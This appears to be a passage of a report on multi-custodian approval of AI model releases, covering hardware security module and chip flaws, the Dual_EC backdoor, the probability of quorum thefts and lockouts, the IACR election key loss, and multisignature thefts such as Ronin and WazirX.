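The DNS root's officers, safes and cameras protect a key that is stored whole inside one manufacturer's device. If the device has a flaw, the officers can follow every step of the ceremony script and still lose the key. The five custodians could have a similar problem even with separate keys, because all five might depend on the same chip, software library or mathematical standard.

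### A quorum in firmware and a quorum in mathematics

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small computer that generates keys, stores them and uses them on request, so the keys never reach the server it is attached to. Many models erase their keys if someone tries to open the case. The server sends requests using a set of commands, usually those defined by the PKCS #11 standard. The HSM's built-in software, called firmware, accepts or rejects each request.

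An m-of-n rule on such a device is a condition that the firmware checks. In an early version of Estonia's internet voting system, for example, one HSM held the only key that could decrypt the ballots, and would use it once enough election officials had inserted their "cryptosticks". As Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira point out in *REACTIVE*, the secrecy of the votes relied entirely on that HSM. Some models also encrypt the stored key under a secret divided among the cards, so that someone who steals an idle device still needs a quorum. But once enough cards are inserted, the device has the whole key, and only its firmware limits what it signs.

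When separate devices jointly produce a threshold signature, no firmware has to enforce the threshold of three. Two shares don't determine the key, so an attacker who takes over two devices still cannot sign. An HSM usually needs custom programs to take part, and Benaloh and colleagues say the main disadvantages of HSMs are cost and operational complexity, especially for this kind of work.

Separate devices also help only if they can fail separately. Benaloh and colleagues studied elections in which several trustees each hold part of the decryption key, and found that the trustees typically all run identical software from a single source. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, ordinary citizens operated devices with preinstalled software. The devices and copies of the keys on thumb drives then went into safes that the election administrator controlled. Swiss Post used more varied software, with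 four keys on machines running Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu and Windows, but three of those are versions of Linux, and Swiss Post controls all four machines. Software outside the devices can also be a shared dependency. In 2025, attackers altered the web interface that signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit relied on.

### Flaws in certified devices

In 2019 researchers at Ledger, a maker of hardware wallets, reported 14 flaws in one HSM model from a major vendor. According to Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019), an attacker who had broken into the server could take over the attached HSM without a password, copy every key and make future keys predictable. Another flaw, in the check on firmware updates, let an attacker install a backdoor that survived a full update. According to Black Hat's listing for the talk, *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019), major banks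 and large cloud providers use the vendor's products. The vendor has since fixed the flaws.

The main cause was ordinary programming errors in how the firmware handled malformed requests. The researchers got past the login by altering the program that checked it. The same device would have enforced a rule requiring three cards, so that rule would probably have failed too.

Ledger, which sold a custody service built on HSMs, argued that the findings did not discredit the devices. It also argued that multiparty computation, the family of methods that includes threshold signing, was not ready to replace them. The flaws that researchers found in threshold ECDSA libraries four years later support this second claim. But Ledger admitted that buyers have almost no independent information about HSMs, because the devices are expensive, kept in secure rooms and seldom available to outside researchers.

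Some flaws weaken keys when they are created, and new firmware cannot repair those keys. In October 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their partners disclosed such a flaw, called ROCA, in a library from the German chipmaker Infineon. The library picked prime numbers of a special form so that slow chips could generate RSA keys quickly. This left so few possibilities that an attacker could work out a private key from its public key, at an estimated cost of up to $40,000 for a common key size. The library had been in use since at least 2012, in smartcards, security tokens and laptops from several brands. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. Five custodians who each bought a different brand of card to avoid a shared flaw could still all have had Infineon chips.

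In September 2024, the French company NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK, another flaw in Infineon's software. The duration of one step of an ECDSA signature varied slightly with the secret nonce, and an attacker could measure the variation from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The attack requires physical access to the device and about €11,000 of equipment, so it mainly endangers tokens that someone can steal or borrow. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level certification evaluations. Owners of older YubiKey 5 tokens could not remove it, because those tokens do not accept new firmware.

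### The COLDCARD thefts

The COLDCARD, a device that stores bitcoin keys offline, derives all of them from a seed, a random number it generates once. In March 2021 its maker, Coinkite, moved the firmware to a new cryptographic library. The firmware contained two functions with the same name, one that read the hardware random-number generator and a general-purpose software version that had come with another component. Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026) explains that a setting meant to disable the software version did not work, so the device used that version to generate seeds.

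The seeds should have had 128 bits of randomness. Coinkite estimates that those from older models had about 40 bits, or roughly a trillion possibilities, few enough to search. Newer models had about 72 bits because they mixed in random values from two additional chips. An analysis by the company Block found that only 32 bits of that extra randomness reached the generator, according to Bitcoin Optech (2026), a newsletter for developers.

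The first thefts were on 29 July 2026. Coinkite released corrected firmware two days later, but owners also had to create new seeds and move their coins. Galaxy Research put the losses at 1,778.84 bitcoin, or about $112.7 million, from more than 8,600 addresses, according to Faisal (2026) in *Coldcard's $112 Million Bitcoin Flaw Hid for Five Years*. eSecurity Planet's *Coldcard RNG Flaw Linked to Suspected $88.6M Bitcoin Theft* reports that researchers had not confirmed by computation that the flaw caused every theft.

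At least 15 security reviews had missed the flaw. The source code was public, and reviewers had confirmed that the firmware contained the right random-number code, but nobody had checked that the seed generator used it. Statistical tests did not reveal the problem because the weak generator's output also looked random. Before the thefts, an AI-assisted audit in May and June listed 85 possible issues but not this one, and Coinkite's own review with a leading model found nothing serious. After the thefts, several developers quickly reproduced the attack with help from AI models. Coinkite considers it plausible but unproven that the thieves also used AI to find the flaw.

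Newer COLDCARDs contain chips from three vendors. When Ledger's researchers attacked one of those chips, Coinkite pointed out that stealing a seed would require compromising all three. Trezor's Safe 7 wallet relied on the same principle in June 2026, when its chip designer disclosed a flaw in one of the wallet's three security layers. The flaw cannot be patched on existing devices, but Crypto India Magazine's *Trezor and Tropic Square Disclose TROPIC01 Chip Vulnerability in Safe 7 Wallet* reports that the chip does not store the private keys. Using several chips can protect a stored seed, but not one that was generated with too little randomness.

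Decentralized (2026), a pseudonymous bitcoin user, concedes that a multisignature wallet using devices from different manufacturers would have protected every victim, but argues against recommending one to everybody. The owner of a 2-of-3 wallet needs two private keys and a file describing all three public keys and how the wallet combines them, and people often back up the keys but forget the file. That objection is reasonable for an individual who has never practised recovering a wallet. But five institutions with staff and written procedures can keep copies of the file, which does not by itself let anyone sign.

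### A vendor that worked for someone else

Nobody has shown that any of these flaws was deliberate, but the Swiss company Crypto AG did weaken its products on purpose. It sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought the company and arranged for many customers to receive machines whose messages the two agencies could read. The BND left in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The Washington Post and German and Swiss broadcasters published the full story in February 2020.

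The machines encrypted and decrypted normally, so customers had little reason to complain. Even if a government had required three officers to operate one, the CIA would still have read the messages. The vendor's nationality and ownership therefore matter to the custodians. The regulator and its foreign counterpart may each refuse a device whose maker answers to the other's government, and the easiest solution is to let them buy from different makers.

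### When the supplier leaves

Even an honest supplier can stop making a sound product. In April 2023 IANA learned that the manufacturer of its Keyper HSMs was leaving the business and planned no successor. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) adds that the devices could not move a private key to another vendor's HSM. That restriction makes theft harder, but it also meant IANA could not change supplier without replacing the root key on resolvers around the world. It bought spare Keypers in the meantime. In October 2026, three and a half years after IANA learned of the manufacturer's exit, the root began using a key made on the new devices.

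ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) reports that IANA tested devices from Thales and Utimaco to replace the Keyper. It chose the Thales Luna, partly because its built-in display makes its operation more transparent. The Keyper used separate keys for authorising operations and for encrypting backups, while the Luna uses one for both. This makes the authorisation credentials at the two sites identical, so only the keys to the deposit boxes still tie each officer to one site.

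IANA also accepted a lower physical security rating. Its rules had required Level 4, the highest level of the US government standard FIPS 140-2, but the Luna was undergoing certification at Level 3 of the newer FIPS 140-3. In IANA's view, the main difference is that a Level 4 device detects intrusion and erases its keys even when switched off, which requires a battery that can fail. IANA argued that it would respond to a break-in the same way at either level. That is convincing as long as the guards and cameras detect the break-in. If they missed it, a Level 4 device might still erase the key before the intruder could copy it.

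*Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (Wessels, 2025) reports that Verisign had also used Keypers for its zone-signing key and scheduled a move to a Thales HSM for 1 July 2025. Although the two organisations check each other's work, one manufacturer's exit had therefore disrupted both root keys, and both now depend on another shared supplier, Thales.

Threshold signing would make it easier to leave a supplier. A group can add a new device and remove an old one by refreshing the shares, as described earlier for departing members. The public key stays the same, so verifiers do not have to change anything.

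### Shared mathematics

Devices from five unrelated vendors may still follow the same standard. In 2006 NIST standardised Dual_EC, a random-number generator from the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence service. It used two public constants, P and Q, and the standard gave no proof that the designers had picked them at random. The danger was that someone might know the number relating P to Q, much as Pedersen's scheme requires that nobody know which power of g equals h.

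In a toy version that uses the earlier arithmetic modulo 103, let Q be 8 and P be 8³, or 100. If the generator's internal number is 5, it outputs Q⁵, or 14, and its next internal number is P⁵, or 66. Someone who knows the exponent 3 can cube the output 14 to get the same 66. From then on, that person can predict everything the generator produces, including new keys.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. NIST advised against using Dual_EC in 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden raised suspicions about the NSA's role, and later removed it from the standard. In 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and outside researchers found that an intruder had replaced the constant Q. Changing that one number could let an intruder take over such a weakness, no matter who first designed it.

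Similar suspicions surrounded the elliptic curves that NIST standardised in 2000, including the one DNSSEC most often uses for ECDSA. Each curve was generated by hashing a number called a seed, which the NSA supplied without explanation. Sceptics worried that the NSA had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a secret weakness. Others thought the seeds were hashes of a joke about an NSA mathematician. Security Cryptography Whatever's podcast episode *'Jerry Solinas deserves a raise' with Steve Weis* (2023) covers the search for their origin. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had traced the seeds, in under half an hour, to an ordinary random-number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and accepted the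 claim in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026). This origin makes a backdoor much less plausible, but it came to light 26 years after the curves became a standard. Designers can avoid such doubts by deriving constants from a published phrase or a well-known number such as pi.

A cryptographic scheme can also have a mathematical weakness that nobody planted. HAWK, a candidate for a new NIST signature standard designed to resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a better attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. The attack used a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before. For the smallest version of HAWK, it reduced the expected work to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger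 versions remained impractical to attack, but they would have needed keys twice as long to regain their intended security.

No organisation was relying on HAWK, and the attack does not affect ML-DSA. Public competitions are meant to find such flaws. Still, the researcher who guided the model was not an expert in lattices, which suggests that years without a successful attack are weaker evidence of security than they used to be. A similar attack on the custodians' own algorithm would compromise all five keys at once, whatever hardware they had bought.

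Published proofs need checking as well. Few papers define distributed key generation for elections with any choice of threshold, and Benaloh and colleagues found that the protocol in one of them is insecure. A dishonest majority of trustees can choose the election key, a case missing from the paper's proof. The voting system Belenios cited the paper but had added its own check, which Benaloh and colleagues proved sufficient.

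### What the remedies cost

Certification gives buyers a minimum standard, but certified products can still have serious flaws. Under FIPS 140-3, a laboratory tests a device against requirements for physical protection, key handling, self-tests and other features. Sophos (2019) reports that the HSM Ledger's researchers broke was certified at Level 3 of the previous standard. In 2013 the OpenSSL project discovered that its certified version of Dual_EC had passed the required tests despite a bug that made it unusable. Certificates also apply to particular firmware versions, so after a vendor fixes a flaw, a buyer may have to choose between the certified version and the fixed one.

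Reproducible firmware prevents a vendor from secretly distributing a program that differs from the one reviewers have read. Outsiders compile the published source code and confirm that the result matches the vendor's release bit for bit. However, compiling the COLDCARD code would have reproduced its flaw, and a malicious device can misreport which firmware it is running.

A second device can check some of the first one's work. COLDCARD owners who had added at least 50 private dice rolls to their seeds were safe, because 50 rolls supply about 129 bits of randomness. Entering the same rolls into another vendor's device can confirm that the first one used them correctly, though the second device then holds the seed as well. Signatures are harder to check, because a malicious device could choose nonces that gradually reveal the key to its maker while every signature still verifies. Some wallets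 prevent this by having the connected computer contribute to each nonce. The RSA signatures that the DNS root uses have no nonce, so a device cannot leak the key this way.

Using several vendors is the most general remedy. Under the 3-of-5 rule, no vendor should supply more than two of the custodians, because a flaw in three devices would let an attacker forge an approval, and a recall of three would stop the custodians from acting. The custodians therefore need at least three vendors. The limit of two also applies to chips and software libraries, which vendors do not always disclose. With several vendors, staff must learn several procedures, and each device needs its own updates. Mixing vendors is much easier with separate signatures than with a threshold signature, since each custodian can use any device that produces a standard signature.

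Each custodian could sign every approval twice, once with ML-DSA and once with the hash-based SLH-DSA, so that an attacker would have to break both algorithms. The second signature adds at least 7,856 bytes per custodian, which is negligible for a server about to load a terabyte of model weights but possibly too much for a small chip.

The program that checks approvals can also be a single point of trust. If every server uses the same one, a flaw in it could let a model run with no signatures. The custodians could require two independently written programs to accept an approval before the model loads, but a fault in either program would then block a legitimate release.

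## How large should the quorum and the threshold be?

Raising the threshold makes hostile approvals harder to obtain but legitimate ones easier to block, as does adding a second program to check approvals. We can calculate the size of both effects with elementary probability.

### Theft, lockout and delay

Let p be the chance that an attacker gains control of a particular custodian's key within a year, whether by theft, bribery or threats. Let q be the chance that a particular custodian can't act when the others need them. The attacker succeeds with at least m keys, and the group is locked out when more than n−m custodians are missing. If each custodian's fate is independent of the others', the chance that the attacker controls exactly k of the n keys is C(n,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k custodians from n. Therefore

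P(hostile quorum) = the sum of C(n,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k) for k = m to n.

The chance of a lockout is the same sum with q in place of p, starting at k = n−m+1. Reliability engineers use this formula for machines that run as long as enough of their parts work. *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark* (Torrado, 2026) uses it as the baseline for measuring what changes when parts do not fail independently.

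Suppose p and q are both 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance that the attacker controls exactly three keys is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. The chance of exactly four is 0.003% and the chance of all five is almost zero, so the total is 0.12%.

To estimate how the quorum affects speed, suppose that each of five custodians takes an hour on average to respond and that response times follow an exponential distribution, so someone who has not yet answered is as likely to do so in the next minute as they were in the first. The first answer then arrives after an average of 1/5 of an hour, the second 1/4 of an hour later and the third 1/3 of an hour after that, so a quorum of three takes 0.78 hours on average. If all five must respond, the wait between the fourth and fifth answers averages a full hour.

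| Rule | Hostile quorum | Hostile quorum, with a 1% chance of one event compromising everyone | Lockout | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 22.6% | 23.4% | 0.00003% | 0.20 hours |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 0.003% | 0.45 hours |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.12% | 0.78 hours |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.28 hours |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 22.6% | 2.28 hours |

The averages understate how slow unanimity can be. At least three of the five will answer within two hours 98% of the time, but all five will do so only 48% of the time. The exponential model also ignores that custodians sleep and take the same public holidays.

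The best threshold depends on how harmful a hostile approval would be compared with a lockout. Raising the threshold from m to m+1 signatures helps when an attacker controls exactly m keys and hurts when exactly n−m custodians are missing. With five custodians and the 5% figures, requiring a fourth signature is worthwhile only if a hostile approval would do more than 19 times (0.95/0.05) as much harm as a lockout. For a fifth, it would have to do more than 6,859 times (19³) as much. Unanimity therefore makes sense only for actions so dangerous that never being able to take them would do almost no harm by comparison.

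*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) also chooses the threshold by minimising expected loss, for a bitcoin owner who fears both theft and losing keys. It concludes that an owner who improves security, for example by moving keys into a safe, should then raise the threshold. This result depends on the paper's assumption that better security makes each increase in the threshold more effective against thieves. In the binomial model, better security lowers the best threshold. If a hostile approval is 100 times as harmful as a lockout, 4-of-5 is the best rule when p is 5%. If better safes cut p to 0.5%, 3-of-5 becomes the best rule, because a fourth signature would now prevent too few thefts to justify the extra lockouts. In both models, the threshold can be higher when custodians are less likely to lose their keys.

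A 4-of-6 rule is considerably less likely to fail than a 2-of-3 rule, although both require two thirds of the keys. The chance of a hostile quorum falls from 0.73% to 0.009%, and the chance of a lockout falls from 0.73% to 0.22%. Ray and Saraswathi treat the two rules as equivalent because the proportion is the same, and leave the difference to future research.

### One event that reaches everyone

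Larger groups therefore seem better. Going from 3-of-5 to 5-of-9 cuts each risk from 0.12% to 0.003% and slightly shortens the average wait, to 0.75 hours. Polygon's *Multisig Best Practices to Maximize Transaction Security* considers 6-of-9 reasonable for some high-value treasuries, but warns that the difficulty of coordinating a large group could offset the benefit.

The bargain disappears if a single event can compromise everyone, such as a flaw in a chip that all the custodians use. With a 1% chance of such an event, the risk of a hostile quorum under the 3-of-5 rule is

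0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1%. Under the 5-of-9 rule it is 1.0%. Four more custodians, with their own staff, devices and procedures, have reduced the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point. Halving the chance of the shared event would reduce it by half a point.

Nuclear power plants have the same problem with backup safety equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concludes from operating experience that common-cause failures contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable, because such failures can defeat the systems' built-in redundancy.

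Engineers often describe such failures with a beta factor, the fraction of each component's failures that come from events affecting the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and more when components share their environment, design or maintenance. If 1% to 10% of each custodian's 5% risk comes from shared events, the chance of a hostile quorum under the 3-of-5 rule is between 0.16% and 0.58%. But those values describe accidental equipment failures, and an attacker looks for shared weaknesses on purpose, so the custodians should probably assume a higher beta factor.

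The custodians need to ask what could compromise any three of them together, because checking them two at a time for shared weaknesses is not enough. Lagos and Ávila compared several failure models in which the dependence between any two components was the same, with a beta factor of 20%. In systems with 30 components, the first failure disabled an average of 1.24 components in one model and 6 in another. Torrado proves that dependence among larger groups can change a system's reliability even when every pair behaves the same.

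In the extreme case, five custodians who always fail together are no better than one. Both risks are then 5%, whatever the threshold.

### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not decrypt the results of its 2025 election because it needed private keys from all three trustees, and one of them, Moti Yung, had lost his. The other two had supplied their parts. Members had voted between 17 October and 16 November using Helios, an open-source system that encrypts ballots. Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* quotes the association calling the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The IACR voided the election, scheduled a new one for 21 November to 20 December, and adopted a 2-of-3 rule and written procedures for handling keys. Yung resigned as a trustee.

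Benaloh and colleagues had warned in 2024 that this way of creating election keys, which Helios uses, is even more fragile than a single key, because losing any one of the keys prevents the count. They described simple remedies. In one, three trustees sitting around a table each give a copy of their key to the person on their left. Everyone then has two of the three keys, so any two trustees together have all three. This creates a 2-of-3 rule without any new mathematics.

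With the 5% figures, a 3-of-3 rule has a 14.3% chance of a lockout and a 0.0125% chance of a hostile quorum, while a 2-of-3 rule has a 0.73% chance of each. The change made a lockout about 20 times less likely and a hostile quorum 58 times more likely. heise online's *WTF* describes this as slightly weakening the system, which seems too mild. The IACR had told its members that no two trustees could collude to learn the result or the contents of individual votes, and the change removed that guarantee. Two colluding trustees still could not falsify the count, since anyone can verify it, but they could read the ballots undetected.

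The change was still reasonable if exposing the ballots would be less than 19 times as bad as repeating the election. That is plausible for a professional association, which could reuse its candidate list and electoral roll. It is much less plausible for a national election, where voters may fear reprisals and nobody can make an exposed ballot secret again.

Appointing more trustees would have let the IACR tolerate a lost key while still preventing any two trustees from decrypting votes. In response to *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025), a reader named Clive Robinson suggested a 3-of-5 rule, which would tolerate two lost keys. A 3-of-4 rule would tolerate one.

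The trustees' independence also matters more when two are enough. IACR (2025) published minutes of a board meeting held eight days before voting opened. They list both Yung, a director, and Michel Abdalla, the association's president, who replaced Yung as trustee. Trustees from outside the board would be less exposed to the same pressures, particularly in an election for board seats, though nothing suggests that either man would have misused a key.

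### Weights, groups and organisations

A simple count treats all custodians alike, but the five in the example have very different roles. One alternative is to weight their approvals and require a minimum total, as Shamir did for a company's executives. If the developer counts as two and each of the others as one, with a required total of three, the developer and any one other custodian can approve a release. The chance of a lockout falls from 0.12% to 0.07%, but the chance of a hostile quorum rises to 0.97%, because an attacker who controls the developer needs only one more key.

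A party's weight can also be a misleading measure of its power. If three parties have weights of 50, 49 and 1, and approval requires 51, the party with 1 has exactly as much power as the party with 49. Either can approve together with the largest party, but the two of them reach only 50 without it, so the largest party has a veto.

A grouped rule requires approvals from particular categories of people. Suppose three of the developer's staff and two of the regulator's hold keys, and a release needs two approvals from the developer and one from the regulator. If the keyholders fail independently, the chance of a hostile quorum is 0.07% and the chance of a lockout is 0.97%, the reverse of the weighted example. The rule is far more useful when colleagues are likely to fail together. If there is a 1% chance of an event that compromises all the developer's staff, such as an order from their chief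 executive, an ordinary 3-of-5 rule has a 1.1% chance of a hostile quorum, because those three people are enough for a quorum. Under the grouped rule the chance is 0.17%, because the attacker still needs a keyholder at the regulator.

When each person signs separately, the enforcement point can check the grouped rule. Secret sharing can implement it too. In the earlier example with the secret 7, the dealer could pick 15 at random as the first part and use 9 as the second, since 15 + 9 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17. The dealer would divide the 15 among the developer's staff under a 2-of-3 rule and give the 9 to both of the regulator's staff. Even together, the developer's three staff would learn only the 15, which reveals nothing about the secret.

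Guidance for cryptocurrency projects recommends similar rules. The Security Alliance (SEAL), a group of security specialists, publishes a framework for multisignatures. In its section *Use Case Specific Requirements*, Patka, Arone and colleagues advise that high-value wallets have at least one required signer from outside the organisation. IPTF's guidance on Ethereum for institutions describes quorums that map to internal roles such as operations, compliance and treasury, and to approvals from the other party.

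Custodians that are organisations need internal rules as well. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations* proposes letting organisations join the council, which safeguards more than $14 billion on the Arbitrum blockchain network. Each organisation could have up to three people, any one of whom could sign for it. This keeps members available, but it gives an attacker up to three people to target in each organisation. If all five custodians had three such signers and each person had a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of a hostile quorum under the 3-of-5 rule would be 2.3% instead of 0.12%. With a 2-of-3 rule inside each custodian, both risks would fall to about 0.0004% if colleagues were independent of each other, which is doubtful.

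### Easy to stop, hard to start

The custodians can use different thresholds for different actions. For withdrawals, a hostile quorum could shut down a model needlessly, while a lockout would leave a harmful model running. If leaving a harmful model running is more than 19 times as bad as a needless shutdown, the earlier calculation favours a 2-of-5 rule for withdrawals. Releases may need 4-of-5, because a dangerous release could do far more harm than a late one.

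SEAL's framework has the same asymmetry. *Planning & Classification*, by Patka, Arone and colleagues, suggests thresholds based on how much damage a compromised group could do and how quickly it has to respond. An emergency freeze, which must happen in less than two hours, gets 2-of-4. Large treasuries, which can take one or two days, get 4-of-7, and upgrades to a project's software get 7-of-9 or more. With the 5% figures, the chance of a hostile quorum is 1.4% for the freeze rule and about one in 39 million for 7-of-9, while the chance of a lockout is 0.05% and 0.84% respectively. These thresholds are sensible rules of thumb, but the framework does not derive them from probabilities, and its parts are not entirely consistent. *Secure Multisig Best Practices* calls for at least seven signers once a group holds $1 million, but the classification table gives 3-of-5 for capital allocation, which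 it rates as high impact, with $1 million to $10 million at stake.

A low threshold is safe only if the signers can do nothing except pause the system. Patka and colleagues limit the emergency group to pausing and give it separate keys, so that an attacker who steals those keys cannot use them for an upgrade. They also advise against letting one group both pause and upgrade a system unless upgrades are delayed.

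If two of the five custodians can stop a model but restarting it takes four, the same two can keep it off indefinitely by refusing to approve the restart. Instead, the rules could let two custodians impose a pause that expires after, say, three days unless a third confirms it. Two hostile custodians could then interrupt the model briefly but would need a third to prolong the pause, as long as the rules also stopped them from ordering one pause after another.

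### Delays and rehearsals

A time lock is an enforced delay between approval and execution, during which someone can cancel the action. It can still prevent misuse when a shared flaw has compromised all the custodians. If an independent monitor cancels nine out of ten hostile approvals, the 1.1% risk under the 3-of-5 rule falls to 0.11%, about what it was without the shared event. The monitor must not depend on the same chips, software or managers as the custodians.

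Patka and colleagues recommend delays of 7 to 14 days or more for upgrades, 48 to 72 hours for significant operational changes, and none for an emergency pause. They stress that a time lock is useless if nobody watches the queue. They also want outsiders to run at least one alert channel so that compromised insiders can't suppress the warning. The outside monitor of a treasury should report at least 48 business hours before the delay ends, which is hard to fit into the framework's default of three days, especially over a weekend. Even a short delay is better than none. The cryptocurrency exchange Drift removed its time lock five days before thieves with approvals from two of its five council members took $285 million in April 2026, according to Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol*.

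If any single custodian could cancel a release, the 3-of-5 rule would in practice require all five to accept it. To prevent this, the custodians could require two people to agree to a cancellation, or let four override one. They may also need a way to bypass the delay in an emergency. SEAL's framework allows this if two more signers than the usual quorum approve. A 4-of-7 group would need six signers, but the 3-of-5 group would need all five. If each custodian is independently unavailable 5% of the time, at least one would be missing 22.6% of the time.

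A threshold can also fall over time. Ray and Saraswathi describe a company whose bitcoin needs two of three executives at first, any one of them after a year, and only the chairman after five years, in case the executives lose their keys or die together. In their model, a falling threshold works better when both the owner's and the thief's chances of obtaining the keys decline over time, and a rising one works better when thieves gain access faster than the owner loses it. A falling threshold would suit a sealed backup that the custodians hope never to use. It would be dangerous for releases, because a developer who could not persuade three custodians could wait until two were enough.

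These calculations depend on q, which the custodians can't know unless they test it. Unlike absent custodians, who eventually return, lost keys accumulate unnoticed. If each key has a 5% chance of being lost each year and nobody checks for five years, the chance that a 3-of-5 group can no longer act is 8%. If the custodians check every year and replace any lost keys, the chance of a lockout at any point in those five years is about 0.6%. For emergency groups, Patka and colleagues recommend testing the paging system twice a year and holding a full simulation with every signer once a year. The custodians can also use the simulation to measure how long a quorum takes to respond, and replace the assumed one-hour average with their own figures.

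## How have real quorums been subverted?

In the largest thefts from quorums, attackers exploited something that several key holders shared, such as an employer or the web page on which they reviewed payments. The binomial formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that an attacker wins over each key holder separately. Nearly all the well-documented cases come from cryptocurrency, where a thief can turn a stolen approval into money within minutes and anyone can inspect the transactions afterwards.

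### Keys that depended on one organisation

A bridge lets people use coins from one blockchain on another by locking up the original coins and issuing substitutes. A group of key holders approves each release of the originals. Ronin, a blockchain built for the video game Axie Infinity, had a bridge to Ethereum that released coins when five of nine computers, called validators, had signed. On 23 March 2022, an attacker used five valid signatures to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital dollar. Fortune (2022) put the loss at about $622 million.

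Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building* (2022), traces the theft to one Sky Mavis employee who fell for a targeted phishing message. From there the attacker reached all four company validators. The fifth validator belonged to the Axie DAO, a separate body associated with the game. In November 2021 the DAO had let Sky Mavis sign certain transactions on its behalf to cope with a surge in users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so an intruder in Sky Mavis's systems could still obtain the DAO's signature three months later.

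With independent keys and the earlier 5% figure, the chance of a hostile quorum under a 5-of-9 rule was 0.003%. If four of the keys fall together, the attacker needs only that one event and any one of the other five keys, and the chance rises to

0.05 × (1 − 0.95⁵) ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1%. The forgotten permission removed the second step as well. That left a 5% chance, the same as for a single key.

Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, after a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The company had no proper system for tracking large outflows, so even a 72-hour time lock on withdrawals would probably have expired before anyone noticed the theft.

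According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight. If each of the nine validators has an independent 5% chance of being unavailable, that increases the chance of a lockout from 0.003% to 7.1%, which is tolerable for a few weeks but not longer. Sky Mavis also replaced its own validators, planned to expand the group to 21 and eventually to more than 100, and promised human review of very large withdrawals. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for the North Korean government. The bridge reopened in June, and Sky Mavis repaid users with its own money and a $150 million funding round.

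Ronin first attributed the breach to having too few validators. Who ran them seems more important, because extra validators add no protection if one company runs a quorum of them.

Horizon, a bridge run by the blockchain company Harmony, lost about $100 million on 23 June 2022. The FBI attributed this theft to the Lazarus Group too, in January 2023. Any two of the bridge's five keys could release funds, and a pseudonymous investor had warned in April 2022 that two was too few. Harmony said that it had encrypted the keys twice and that no single machine had access to several of them in readable form, but the intruder decrypted at least two. Harmony then began requiring four of the five keys. The higher threshold helps only if an intruder in Harmony's systems cannot reach the two extra keys.

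Multichain, another bridge operator, used threshold signatures, so no machine was supposed to hold a whole private key. In early July 2023 about $125 million left its wallets without explanation. A week later the remaining staff announced that Chinese police had detained the chief executive, known as Zhaojun, on 21 May and taken his computers, phones and hardware wallets. The servers that held the key shares ran under his personal cloud account. Multichain closed, and nobody has publicly established who moved the money.

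Multichain's customers were locked out before the theft. Some of the bridge's routes stopped working from late May, and staff could not repair them because they had no access to the servers. A threshold is meant to balance the risks of lockout and theft, but here both came from one account. Customers could not have detected this from the threshold signatures, which do not show who holds the shares. The five custodians would be in a similar position if the regulator and the evaluator both rented their signing servers from the cloud operator.

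### Signers who approved something else

In three later thefts, the key holders were real people who used their own keys and believed that they were approving something routine.

WazirX, an Indian exchange, lost about $235 million on 18 July 2024 from a Safe wallet with six key holders. Five worked for WazirX. The sixth was Liminal, a company that supplied the website for preparing payments and was supposed to check each payment before signing it. A payment needed four signatures, normally three from WazirX and then Liminal's. The WazirX staff relied on Liminal's website to see what they were signing, and Liminal signed the harmful transaction too, so the final outside check that made this a good grouped rule on paper failed.

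WazirX said that the website had displayed one transaction while its staff signed another. Liminal denied that anyone had broken into its systems and blamed WazirX's computers. WazirX replied that Google's security firm, Mandiant, had found no sign of intrusion on the signers' three laptops. The governments of the United States, Japan and South Korea attributed the theft to North Korea in January 2025. Customers could not withdraw their remaining cryptocurrency until a Singapore court approved a restructuring, and WazirX reopened in October 2025 with a different custodian.

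Radiant Capital, a lending service that required 3 of 11 signers to approve a transaction, lost about $50 million on 16 October 2024. The signers read the transaction in Safe's interface and simulated its effects, and both looked right. But malware on at least three developers' computers substituted a different transaction before the request reached their hardware wallets, whose screens did not show the contents in a readable form. The malware had arrived a month earlier in a message that seemed to come from a former contractor. When the wallets appeared to return an error, the signers assumed it was an ordinary glitch and signed again.

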